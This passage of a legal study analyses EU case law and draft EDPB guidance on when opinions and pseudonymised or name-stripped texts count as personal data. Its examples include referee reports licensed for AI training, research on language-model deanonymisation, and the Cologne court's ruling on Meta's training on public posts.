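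Investors had to register with proof of their identity and of what they had owned. Those who qualified received a personal link to an online form with seven questions and limited space for answers. The form drew 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, and the system gave each comment a random 33-digit code. Two algorithms flagged 20,101 comments as identical. The SRB's staff, who could not see who had written each comment, sorted the rest by relevance and theme. They kept the comments on the preliminary decision for themselves, and on 17 June 2019 the SRB gave Deloitte access to the 1,104 about the valuation.

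Deloitte saw the codes but never had the database that linked them to people. The SRB had created the codes for auditing, so that it could show a court that it had considered every comment. When several investors had sent the same comment, Deloitte received one copy and could not tell how many had sent it.

### Complaints, annulment and appeal

Late in 2019 the EDPS received five complaints from investors who had filled in the form. The SRB's privacy statement had not told them it might pass their answers to Deloitte. According to a presentation by the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025), some of them said the transfer had exposed their legal strategy in parallel litigation, and that they would have held some information back if they had known. They worried about who would read their arguments, much as a professional might worry about who sees an unpublished idea.

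The EDPS found in June 2020 that the SRB had broken its duty to inform the investors, and reprimanded it. The SRB asked for a review. In a revised decision that November, the EDPS kept the finding but dropped the reprimand because of the safeguards the SRB had used. It still considered the comments to be personal data and Deloitte to be a recipient of them.

The SRB sued, and in April 2023 the General Court annulled the revised decision. Chiara (2025) explains in *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* that the court faulted the EDPS for presuming that opinions relate to their authors without examining the content, purpose or effect of the comments, and for not investigating whether Deloitte had any means of identifying the authors. The EDPS appealed with the EDPB's support, while the European Commission sided with the SRB.

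On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set the General Court's judgment aside. It sent back one argument that the General Court had not examined, about the SRB's right to good administration. The parties withdrew before any court ruled on it, and the case ended on 19 December 2025, as LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*. The EDPS's finding against the SRB therefore stands. Thomas Zerdick, a senior EDPS official, told LaCasse that the Court's judgment remains "fully valid and binding".

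The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, but paragraph 52 of the ruling links that regulation's definition of personal data to the GDPR's, so the ruling also matters to private companies.

### Opinions as information about their authors

The Court held in paragraph 58 that personal opinions or views, "as an expression of a person's thinking, are necessarily closely linked to that person". Because the comments were opinions, the EDPS was entitled to conclude from their content alone that they related to the people who wrote them. Under the Nowak test, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect (paragraph 56), so a regulator who has found a link in the content need not look for another.

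This settles what Nowak had left open: the opinions in the hydrologist's signed comment relate to her, whatever the developer's purpose in copying it.

In paragraph 59, the Court cited its brief remark about examiners in Nowak as authority for this rule about opinions in general. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) also interprets the judgment as extending the reasoning in Nowak.

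The Court was interpreting only the words "relating to" here. Information must also concern someone who is identified or identifiable, and paragraph 69 requires that to be examined separately. An unsigned remark that nobody can trace is therefore anonymous, even though it is somebody's opinion. Some readers have taken the rule too far, including Burton, whose *Rethinking Personal Data* advises companies to treat every opinion as personal data by default, even if they later anonymise it.

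The Court did not define "opinion" and did not need to, because the parties agreed that the comments expressed their authors' personal views (paragraph 60). Nobody separated the complaints from the calculations in the 1,104 comments, although comments on a bank's valuation may well have contained both.

A grievance is the easiest case. An investor who writes that the valuation was unfair and cost him his savings is giving his view of his own situation, which paragraph 58 plainly covers.

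A professional judgment is probably covered as well, even if it is not about the person who made it, as when the hydrologist writes that a flood model underestimates peaks on small rivers. The examiner in Nowak was also a professional assessing someone else's work, and the Court had already held in the pesticide case that a professional setting does not take information outside the definition. Both cases weigh against the possible argument that "personal opinions" means private ones.

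A technical method is harder to classify than an opinion. An instruction to run the model 500 times with different soil settings and keep the ten runs that best match the flood record does not state a view. If every "expression of a person's thinking" relates to the thinker, the method relates to whoever devised it. But that reading would also cover recipes, proofs and software, and the Court applied the phrase only to opinions and views, so the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. Under it, a recommendation of the method relates to the person who made it, but the method alone does not unless something else connects it with that person.

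This distinction will seldom matter in a signed comment, because the fact that she proposed the method is personal data in any case. It matters when another engineer restates the method in new words without mentioning her. The text then no longer expresses any opinion of hers, and the ruling gives her little to rely on.

Paragraph 58 does not cover a plain statement of fact, such as the height of a river on a given day. Facts can be personal data, but someone has to show that their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. The measurement alone relates to nobody, but "I measured the river at dawn on Sunday" relates to its author because it shows where she was and what she was doing.

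### From Breyer to Scania: who must be able to identify the author

Lawyers had long disagreed about whose ability to identify a person counts. On the absolute view, data is personal for everyone as long as anyone can connect it to an individual. On the relative view, the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

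Breyer (C-582/14), decided in 2016, concerned the IP addresses of people who had visited German government websites. Only a visitor's internet provider could identify the person behind an address. The Court still held that the addresses could be personal data for the website's operator, if the operator had a realistic, legal way to get the provider's information.

In 2023 the Court decided Scania (C-319/22), a dispute over the information that a truck manufacturer must give to independent repairers and parts dealers, including vehicle identification numbers. Such a number does not name anyone, but a person with the registration papers can match it to an owner. The Court held that such data can become personal when a controller makes it available to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone. It is then personal data for those people and, indirectly, for the controller that supplied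 it.

The EDPS argued that the investors' comments were personal data for everyone because the SRB's list existed. At the hearing, it distinguished both earlier cases, in which remote third parties held the identifying information. The SRB and Deloitte, by contrast, were contractual partners working on the same task, and the EDPS thought it artificial to consider their positions separately.

The Court did not accept this, and held in paragraph 86 that coded data is not personal "in all cases and for every person". Coded data is not automatically anonymous either, because pseudonymisation by definition means that identifying information exists somewhere (paragraph 73). The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which held the list, but they might not be personal data for Deloitte if two conditions in paragraph 77 are met. Deloitte must be unable to undo the coding while it controls the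 comments, and the coding must in fact stop it from identifying the authors by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information.

The threshold comes from earlier cases. Under paragraph 82, a means of identification does not count if identification is prohibited by law or impossible in practice, for example because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. In paragraph 81, the Court recalled a 2024 case about a press release that described a person without naming them. It had asked whether readers could identify the person with the help of the internet, rather than relying on the fact that the body issuing the release knew who it was.

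Paragraph 85 applies the rule from Scania to data that a recipient passes on. If Deloitte passed the comments to a third party, and one could not rule out that the third party had reasonable means of identifying the authors, the comments would be personal data for that transfer and for any later processing by the third party.

The judges did not decide whether Deloitte itself could have identified anyone. The EDPS said that nothing had prevented Deloitte from doing so, but the outcome did not depend on this. The judgment therefore sets out a test for when coded opinions stop being personal data for a recipient, but gives no example of opinions that passed it.

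### What the collector must tell contributors

The SRB lost because it had not told the investors, when it collected their comments, who might receive them. For the purpose of the duty to inform, whether the commenters are identifiable must be judged at the time of collection and from the controller's position (paragraph 111). The SRB knew who the investors were, so it had to tell them about possible recipients whether or not the comments would be personal data for Deloitte (paragraph 112).

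The Court explained in paragraphs 108 and 109 that people need this information to decide whether to hand over their data, and so that nobody transfers it against their will. A test based on the recipient's ability to identify them would come too late, because the recipient would already have the data.

The SRB had relied on the investors' consent, and the Court pointed out that consent may be invalid if people don't know who will receive their data. Burton thinks this was decisive, but adds that people also need to know the recipients if a controller relies on legitimate interests, since they could hardly object otherwise. The duty to inform them does not depend on the legal ground, so a company is unlikely to avoid it by choosing a ground other than consent.

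For the investors who feared for their legal strategy, the EDPS did little more than confirm that the SRB should have told them about Deloitte and recommend better notices in future. It did not order Deloitte to return the comments or disregard the arguments in them.

### Referee reports for an AI developer

The same arrangement could easily arise in AI training. A journal publisher might hold 40,000 referee reports, the confidential assessments in which specialists advise whether to publish a paper, including several by the hydrologist. The publisher could replace the referees' names with codes, keep the list matching codes to names, and license the reports to an AI developer.

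The reports are always personal data for the publisher, because they consist largely of professional judgments and the publisher can look up who wrote each one. It needs a legal ground for passing them on. It must also tell referees about the developer, or at least about the category of recipients, because Article 13 of the GDPR contains the same duty that the SRB breached. Many of the reports will have been written before anyone thought of selling them for this purpose, and Article 13(3) requires notice before a controller uses data for a new purpose. If the hydrologist asks for her reports or objects to the sale, the publisher has to deal with her request and cannot answer that the copies carry only codes.

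If the developer cannot obtain the list or recognise referees in some other way, the reports are not personal data for the developer, and the GDPR does not apply to its use of them. The Court accepted in paragraph 89 that a body with no way of identifying someone cannot have obligations that require it to do so. Burton points out that a person who sends an access or erasure request directly to such a recipient may get no useful answer, because the recipient can neither confirm nor deny that it holds anything of theirs. The hydrologist would have to go back to the publisher, which may no longer control the developer's copy.

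A contract that forbids the developer from identifying referees would presumably help, but the Court referred to identification "prohibited by law" and did not say whether a contractual ban has the same effect.

Codes would do much less to hide who wrote the hydrologist's forum comment, because a search engine can still trace it to her. The investors had answered through personal links, and the publisher's reports are confidential, so a recipient cannot simply search online for either the answers or the reports. But even a confidential report may reveal who wrote it, for instance by pressing the authors to cite one hydrologist's papers. The EDPB's criteria on anonymisation address how to judge such clues across a whole corpus.

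It also matters who the developer is working for. If it only builds a tool for the publisher, on the publisher's instructions, it may be a processor. Chiara suggests that the reports should then be assessed from the position of the controller, here the publisher, which would make them personal data for the developer's work too. The Court did not decide this, because the EDPS did not describe Deloitte as a processor until the appeal, which was too late. Chiara also sees a possible gap, because a processor that cannot identify anyone might in theory reuse the material for its own purposes, such as training algorithms, without triggering data protection rules, provided that the controller had told people this might happen. A developer that licenses the reports to train its own model chooses its own purposes, so it has a better claim to be judged by its own ability to identify people.

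If the developer releases the reports as a dataset and other researchers can recognise the referees, the release is a transfer of personal data under paragraph 85. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) warns that a model's capacity to memorise, infer or reproduce training data may also affect whether people are identifiable. Chiara notes the odd consequence that a company may want to guard against others identifying people in data that is not personal data for the company itself.

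The relative approach gives developers a reason not to learn who the referees are, which works against referees who want credit. The publisher could use the codes to trace any report to its author, so referees could be credited or paid. But a developer that took the list of names to do this would also take on the duties of a controller, while one that never learns whose judgment it is using may have none.

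### Welcome flexibility or a way round the law

Burton welcomes the ruling as a break with regulators' "dogmatic approach" and expects it to encourage companies to invest in stronger privacy technology. Chiara defends it, arguing that data protection law must have limits and that the GDPR's rigid duties are an unnecessary burden on a recipient who cannot identify anyone. The ruling partly addresses Purtova's worry about a law that applies in full to almost everything, because it narrows the definition of personal data for particular holders without denying that opinions are about people.

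The EDPS had warned the judges that anonymisation would become "too easy". A company would only have to give the texts and the names to different organisations. The status of the data would then depend on countless possible recipients, whose means of identifying people nobody could foresee. The EDPS also said that the absolute view would make data protection law borderless and unenforceable. It wanted an assessment of the whole situation, including any close partnership between supplier and recipient. The EDPB feared that companies could share, publish or export coded data without restriction.

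The conditions in paragraphs 77 and 85 partly address this. They cover weak coding and publication to an audience that includes people able to identify the authors. They help less when a developer says it cannot identify anyone and outsiders cannot check. The EDPS had argued that the company making such a claim must prove it, and based its second ground of appeal on the duty to demonstrate compliance. The Court did not examine that ground because the EDPS had already won on the first. Chiara expects regulators and courts to have to audit such claims case by case, which will take resources as well as legal powers.

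*When data relate to us* (2025), a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi, expresses the fear of evasion most strongly. It argues that pseudonymised data is still personal data because re-identification is possible, and that organisations handling it must comply with the whole GDPR. That is correct for whoever holds the list, but the Court rejected it as a general rule in paragraph 86. EDRi has a stronger case when it objects to any test that companies could satisfy simply by saying that they cannot identify people.

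*Context Is Not a Loophole*, from the newsletter digidata, calls much of the early response from campaigners "politically understandable, but legally poor". It argues that if context-dependent anonymisation becomes too unattractive, companies will go on using identifiable data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. This argument has some force for medical statistics or customer records, but it offers less reassurance to a contributor who wants recognition, since both outcomes leave her without credit.

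The EDPB has had to reconsider its advice on pseudonymisation. Its draft Guidelines 01/2025, issued some months before the judgment, treated coded data as personal even when different parties held the codes and the identifying list. Lewis Silkin quotes the passage (paragraph 22), which is hard to reconcile with the judgment. *A critical assessment of the EDPB 01/2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation* also found internal inconsistencies that made the draft's approach to identifiability difficult to follow.

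The EDPB invited companies, campaigners, lawyers and academics to an online meeting in December 2025 to discuss the consequences of the judgment. Its *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) describes work on the pseudonymisation guidelines as ongoing. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) confirms that the EDPB's later draft on anonymisation adopts the relative approach. The Commission has proposed writing a version of that approach into the GDPR.

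Participants at the December meeting disagreed about how much a supplier should have to foresee. According to notes published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, some said that suppliers cannot predict what recipients will do with the data, and others replied that this was no excuse. One suggestion was to require recipients to notify the supplier when they share the data onward. The publisher would then at least learn where the hydrologist's reports went after the developer received them.

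## Whether removing names makes a training corpus anonymous

The SRB replaced investors' names with codes and kept the list that matched them. A developer that simply deletes the names from a corpus has no such list. Whether the remaining text is anonymous depends on what else could identify the author, in the text or outside it. The Court of Justice considered this problem in a 2024 case about a press release that described a scientist without naming her.

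### The unnamed scientist in OC v Commission

The scientist, known in the case as OC, is a Greek university researcher in nanotechnology, energy storage and biomedicine. She led a project at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, in a laboratory run by her father, with a grant of about €1.1 million from the European Research Council's executive agency. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, announced that it had uncovered fraud in a research project. OLAF did not name her, the project or the university in its press release, but it gave the size of the grant and who had awarded it. It also said that the lead researcher was a young Greek woman whose father worked at the university, and that the project was said to involve more than 40 researchers. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter.

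OC sued for damages and lost in the General Court, which considered only whether an average reader could identify her from the press release itself. It disregarded the journalist because he specialised in science and already knew about her. The Court of Justice rejected this approach in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), usually called OC v Commission. Identifying someone indirectly always means combining a text with information from elsewhere, so it made no difference that the journalist had other sources. The law also does not limit who might identify the person, and authorities write press releases partly for journalists.

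The Court of Justice found that two groups of readers could have identified her. People in her field could do so from details such as her sex, her nationality, her father's job, the size of the grant and the location of the project. She did not have to prove that any of them had. Strangers could do so by running a few searches and browsing the funding agency's website, which described about 70 projects based in Greece, with details such as the project manager's name and the amount of funding. The court did not think this effort disproportionate, especially since an accusation of fraud makes readers curious.

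eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* reports that the Court of Justice also found that the General Court had distorted OLAF's final report when it held that part of the press release was accurate. The case then went back to the General Court. LexisNexis' *CJEU clarifies indirect identifiability* (2025) reports that OC won €50,000 on 1 October 2025 for mental distress and damage to her reputation. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* reports that OLAF had breached the principles of lawfulness, necessity and purpose limitation.

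The press release was about OC, whereas the hydrologist's comment in the training corpus is about flood models, so few readers would have the same reason to look for its author. But the details that identified OC were mostly ordinary facts about her work, and they were enough because so few people fitted them. Specialist writing often contains similar details, such as a grant, a laboratory, a river or a collaborator.

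### For whom the data must be anonymous

The EDPB relies on OC v Commission in its draft Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation, which update a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 but had not published a final version by early December, so the details may still change.

Under the draft, a developer has to establish for whom the data should be anonymous. If it will use the corpus only in-house, it assesses the data from its own position. If it releases the corpus, it has to consider everyone who can download it.

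If the developer can identify the authors, the texts are also personal data for a contractor that cleans the corpus on the developer's instructions, even if the contractor could not identify anyone. The Court did not decide this point in EDPS v SRB, but the EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

The developer must also consider who else might obtain the data or help to identify someone in it. The EDPB's list includes rogue employees, the person's friends and colleagues, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals. A developer can usually leave out people who have no access to the corpus and are unlikely to get any. For professional writing, colleagues are probably the most important group, since they know who works on what.

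### What counts as identifying someone

The developer must then decide two legal questions: whether the text relates to a person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. EDPS v SRB largely settled the first question for opinions. The EDPB adds that information may relate to someone even if the link becomes apparent only after further analysis.

The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. In the EDPB's example, a camera shows a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The description "the hydrologist who rebuilt the flood model for this river in 2019" may single out one person in the same way.

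A training corpus can be anonymous even if some chance of identification remains, as long as that chance is insignificant in practice. The means of identification range from reading the document or searching the web to very complex analysis. A company that lacks the necessary skill may still be able to hire someone who has it.

The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident. This weakens the defence a developer would probably find most natural, that it has no interest in who wrote any particular text.

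EDPS v SRB also left open whether a contract can rule out identification. The EDPB says a contractual ban is not a prohibition by law, because the parties can revise or ignore it, and that it can only supplement technical measures. Even a legal prohibition may not be enough if there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will break it, for instance because nobody enforces it. A publisher that licenses referee reports on condition that the developer never identifies the referees would therefore also need technical measures.

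### Two approaches and three criteria

A developer can assess whether data is anonymous in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it considers separately whether each relevant person or organisation could identify people from the data. This follows the legal standard most closely, but the developer may overlook something that one of them knows and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the developer assumes that somebody can use any means of identification that exists, so it may treat some anonymous data as personal.

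The EDPB describes the simplified approach as a voluntary precaution, not a stricter legal standard, so the hydrologist could not use it to prove that a developer holds her personal data. A developer may also combine the two approaches by first checking whether identification is possible at all, and considering particular recipients only if it is.

Both approaches use the same three criteria, and data that meets all of them can safely count as anonymous.

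No Record Isolation means that the data contains no unique combination of attributes relating to a single individual. A "record" here is everything in the dataset known to relate to the same person. PPC Land's *edpb replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes one of the EDPB's examples, a table of five patients. The table fails because each patient has a different combination of sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis.

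According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), data fails the No Linkage test if a record can be linked to one in another dataset that relates, "with certainty or high likelihood", to the same individual. PPC Land gives the example of a board game shop that removes its customers' names and contact details from its purchase records. The shop's data still fails if customers also list their games on a public website and the lists match the purchases. Data is more likely to pass if nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere, as with answers to an opinion survey that contain no demographic details.

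No Inference means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it depends on the data being tested rather than on general knowledge, and if using it could affect that person's rights and interests. In the EDPB's example, someone reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement that green is popular remains anonymous because it is a fact about people in general.

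The draft contains a test for this. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without one person's records, and A the anonymisation procedure. If an inference about that person works equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it does not depend on their data. If it works only from A(D), it depends on their data, and A(D) relates to them. The EDPB also applies this test to AI models, which raises the separate question of what a model retains from its training data.

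### When a corpus fails a criterion

Data that fails a criterion is not automatically personal. If a record is unique, the developer still has to check whether someone could use it to single out the person. PPC Land describes a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but the survey can still be anonymous because nothing connects the answers to an identifiable respondent.

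If a record can be linked to another dataset, the developer checks whether the combined information identifies the person. It does if the other dataset contains the person's name. Otherwise, the developer tests the combined information against the three criteria again.

The first criterion, No Record Isolation, does not help much with prose. Almost any text longer than a few sentences is unique, so a corpus of verbatim writing will nearly always fail it, as the cinema survey does. Whether the authors are identifiable will usually depend on what their texts reveal and what other material is available for comparison.

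The EDPB is much stricter about whole datasets, treating one as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If some people remain identifiable and the developer does not treat their data separately, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data. A dataset that includes people's names or email addresses needs no further test, so a corpus like the Common Pile, whose cleaning left authors' names in place, is not anonymous.

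Developers probably could not meet this standard for a corpus taken from the open web. Nobody could examine the billions of documents behind a model like Olmo 3 one by one. *Anonymisation After SRB*, from the newsletter digidata, welcomes the EDPB's contextual approach but calls the framework "too operationally burdensome" to simplify the law. A publisher could realistically assess a small, curated collection, such as 40,000 referee reports.

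### How well language models identify authors

Scholars identified authors from their writing long before language models existed. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, can help attribute a disputed text when there are only a few possible authors. Computer scientists later showed that records without names could also identify people. In one study, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. But these methods needed either structured data, such as ratings, or many hours of work by a skilled investigator.

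Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models remove this obstacle. They reported recall, the share of people the system correctly identified, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct, not counting cases where it declined to answer.

In the first experiment, the researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user based on that user's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the others, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

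Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of a professional author. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some details to protect their privacy. The researchers ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. It named 11 people. The researchers checked these answers by hand and judged nine to be correct, though they could not be certain. The scientists had not published the interviews under their names elsewhere, so a simple search for their words would not have identified them. An earlier study had shown that an agent could match the projects described in such interviews to published papers.

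Lermen and colleagues also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set the system to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99 per cent of its answers were correct, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older method, adapted from the Netflix study, found 0.1 per cent. The exact figure for the new system is uncertain, because it found only 33 per cent in a separate test of the effect of pool size, with the same number of candidates and the same share of correct answers.

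A larger pool of candidates made the task only slightly harder. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. A large corpus may therefore protect its authors' anonymity less than one might expect.

The amount of text mattered more. The researchers split the posts of each of 9,781 users of Reddit film forums into two profiles, then used the system to match the profiles. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of users whose profiles had only one film in common and 48.1 per cent of those whose profiles had ten or more.

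These results probably overstate the danger to an ordinary author. People who link their accounts to LinkedIn may not have tried to hide who they are, and the researchers acknowledge that such profiles are easier to identify than most. The researchers still expect a similar error rate for other people, because a well-calibrated system would give no name when its confidence is low. That is less certain, because in most of these tests the right person was always among the candidates, and when the right person is missing, any name the system gives is wrong.

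Most of the experiments also used a person's whole posting history. They do not show that a model could identify the author of a single 600-word comment from its style alone. The interviews are the closest comparison, and their content seems to have revealed who the scientists were.

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) is more encouraging about removing identifiers. It reports a study that ran fifteen automatic detectors on clinical documents, and concludes that combining enough detectors makes it "very safe" to replace the identifiers in such texts. But the aim there was to protect the patients described in the texts. While software can find and replace a patient's name or date of birth in a discharge letter, it cannot remove an author's distinctive argument without removing what makes the text valuable.

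The law's test depends partly on how much effort identification takes, so the falling cost of identification may matter more than the exact success rates. Lermen and colleagues observe that their system uses the same clues as a skilled investigator, but at lower cost. The EDPB likewise expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people. A text that was anonymous when a developer collected it may therefore become personal data later, even if the text is unchanged.

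### The hydrologist's comment without her name

If the developer copies the hydrologist's comment word for word but removes her name, the copy is almost certainly still personal data while the signed original is on the forum. It contains her opinions, so it relates to her, and a search for any of its sentences leads to her name. It is personal data for the developer, for any contractor working on the developer's instructions and for anyone else who receives the corpus, even if none of them has run the search.

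Whether the comment is anonymous is less clear if the forum closes and the signed page disappears. A developer that keeps its original crawl can still match the nameless copy to the signed one, much as the SRB could use its list. The comment might still be anonymous for a company that receives only the cleaned corpus, if no web archive or repost still shows it with the hydrologist's name.

The content could still identify her. If she mentions that she tested the method on a particular river while working for the regional water authority, other hydrologists may know who wrote the comment. A stranger could look for conference papers about that river and might have a shorter list to check than the 70 Greek research projects in OC v Commission. If she discusses only soil settings and peak flows in general terms, the comment gives far fewer clues to her identity.

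A colleague might also recognise an unnamed writer by her style, perhaps from a favourite phrase or a long-standing objection to the standard method. This would matter only if the colleague had access to the corpus or was likely to get it. The EDPB also requires the result to be accurate and reliable enough to distinguish the person and treat her differently, so a vague suspicion would not be enough. The objection alone might not identify her, because several people in a small field might share it.

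How the developer removes her name also matters. Suppose she has posted 300 comments. If the developer replaces her name with "contributor 4471" on all of them, they stay linked as one large record, and the Reddit results suggest that she would be far easier to identify. Each comment reveals much less if the developer deletes her name and separates the comments.

A developer could go further and have a language model rewrite the comment. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping mention replacing real data with synthetic data as a possible measure. Rewriting would prevent a reader from tracing the comment by searching for her exact words, but it would not remove her argument or the mentions of the river and the employer. If the new text still expresses her opinion and a reader can work out whose opinion it is, the text may still be her personal data.

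### Her method in someone else's words

Another engineer might explain the calibration method in a textbook without mentioning her or her comment. That text is probably not her personal data, whoever holds it. It describes how to calibrate a flood model and does not express her views or record anything she did. Training does not ordinarily link it to her by purpose or effect either. Because the text does not relate to her, it is not her personal data even if someone could identify her. It may still be personal data about the engineer who wrote it.

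The EDPB's example about Connor suggests that the textbook's description of her method does not become information about her just because every specialist in her field knows the method is hers. A reader who recognises the method can infer that she invented it, and that statement is personal data about her. But the reader draws on knowledge of the field to make the inference, and the textbook contains only a description of the method.

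There is some room for argument, because the EDPB accepts that a link to a person may be hidden and take further work to reveal. But if that applied to the origin of every idea, most of a textbook would be personal data about the living people who first thought of the ideas in it.

The answer changes if the engineer credits her. "The method proposed by" followed by her name is information about her, and so is "a method proposed last spring by a hydrologist at the regional water authority" if that description fits only one person. The GDPR therefore applies to the part of the text that credits her, but it gives her no claim if the engineer uses the method without acknowledgement.

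### Removing names is also processing

The EDPB confirms that the GDPR applies as soon as web scraping involves collecting or storing personal data, so it covers a developer that plans to remove names later. Deleting the names is a further operation on that data, so it needs a legal ground under Article 6. If a text reveals something especially sensitive, such as the author's health, the developer also needs an exemption under Article 9.

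The developer does not always need a separate legal ground for anonymisation. If anonymisation is part of the same activity as the earlier processing and serves the same purposes, the EDPB presumes that the same ground covers both. Private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI often rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned.

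Anonymising the data promptly counts in the developer's favour in that exercise, especially if the developer also deletes the original data, because it can limit the effect on the data subject. This makes sense for a patient whose records a hospital wants to study, but less sense for a hydrologist who wants credit. The EDPB's draft does not suggest that a developer should keep an author's name for the author's benefit.

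The developer must also tell people clearly that it will use their personal data to produce anonymous data. It should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in it can still be identified, and it should document how it anonymised the data and tested the result. The claim of "robust anonymization" in the report on JoyAI-LLM Flash would need such evidence to support a legal conclusion.

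*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over data it had wrongly treated as anonymous.

### What anonymisation removes and leaves

If anonymisation succeeds for the company holding the text, the GDPR no longer applies to that company's handling of it. The company needs no legal ground under the GDPR to store the text or train a model on it. It does not have to give the hydrologist a copy, erase the text at her request or consider her objection to its use.

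This exemption doesn't cover anyone who can still identify her, such as a publisher that keeps the names of its referees. Anonymisation also doesn't excuse an earlier breach, such as collecting her signed comment without a legal ground. The text becomes personal data again if new technology or newly available information later makes it realistic to identify her. The EDPB advises companies to reassess that risk from time to time.

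Anonymising her comment does not affect any copyright in it, or any contract or duty of confidence that restricts its use. It does not give the developer a new licence or give her a claim to the method. She does lose the right to ask the developer whether it has her comment, which she may need to know before she can rely on any other right.

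## Public posts used by Meta, and the rights of a person whose data is used

A developer that copies the hydrologist's signed comment needs a legal ground for doing so. This is often legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which does not require her consent. In 2025 a German court considered whether this ground allowed Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to train a language model on public posts by its European users.

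### Meta's plan and the Irish regulator

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its model on posts that adults had shared publicly. It informed users that June. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) recounts that noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, then complained to authorities in 11 member states. The DPC also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training. In December 2024, at the DPC's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued an opinion accepting that legitimate interests could in principle justify training a model on personal data.

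Meta announced a revised plan on 14 April 2025. From 27 May it would use what adults had posted publicly since opening their accounts, including comments, reviews, photos and activity in public groups, along with their exchanges with Meta's AI features. Users who did not want this could fill in an objection form or make their posts private.

In a statement on 21 May, the DPC (2025) listed the changes it had obtained, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, the removal of some identifiers from the data and filters on the model's output. The DPC did not declare the training lawful, and it required a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards worked.

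LinkedIn went through a similar process before it began training AI on its European members' data in November 2025. The DPC (2025) said that LinkedIn had reduced the amount of data it would use, added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content, and let members opt out in their settings. The DPC stressed that it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, but saw no need to intervene for the time being. Professionals who post ideas on LinkedIn therefore have no regulator's decision on whether the training is lawful.

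### The Cologne judgment

Before Meta began training AI on public posts, the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court held a hearing on 22 May 2025 and refused the injunction the next day (case 15 UKl 2/25). Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges assessed the case only provisionally, and Meta had to show only that its version of the facts was more likely true than not. The application did not cover people's exchanges with Meta's AI.

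A controller can rely on legitimate interests only if it pursues a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data for that purpose, and the interests of the people concerned do not override its own.

The court readily accepted Meta's interest as legitimate, since a commercial aim can be legitimate. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that suited regional customs and could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday or draft a text. The judges considered this interest specific enough, and they found it real rather than speculative because Meta was about to start.

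On necessity, the consumer centre argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data instead, and that it had to justify each item of personal data. Meta persuaded the court that it had examined synthetic data and found it less suitable (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The court also warned against setting requirements that a developer could not fulfil.

The court attached great importance to the posts already being public when it weighed the two sides' interests. Anyone could read them or find them with a search engine, so the judges did not expect training to have new social or professional consequences for the people who wrote them. They recognised that a model might reproduce personal data and that Meta could not easily delete data from it afterwards. But they thought Meta's safeguards reduced these risks and that about six weeks was enough time for users to object.

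One of the safeguards was de-identification. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, it covered full names, email addresses, phone numbers, bank accounts and several other identifiers, and Meta added the data to the corpus in unstructured form. De-identification did not make the posts anonymous, and faces in photos remained visible. The court still counted it in Meta's favour, but it does not help a professional who wants credit.

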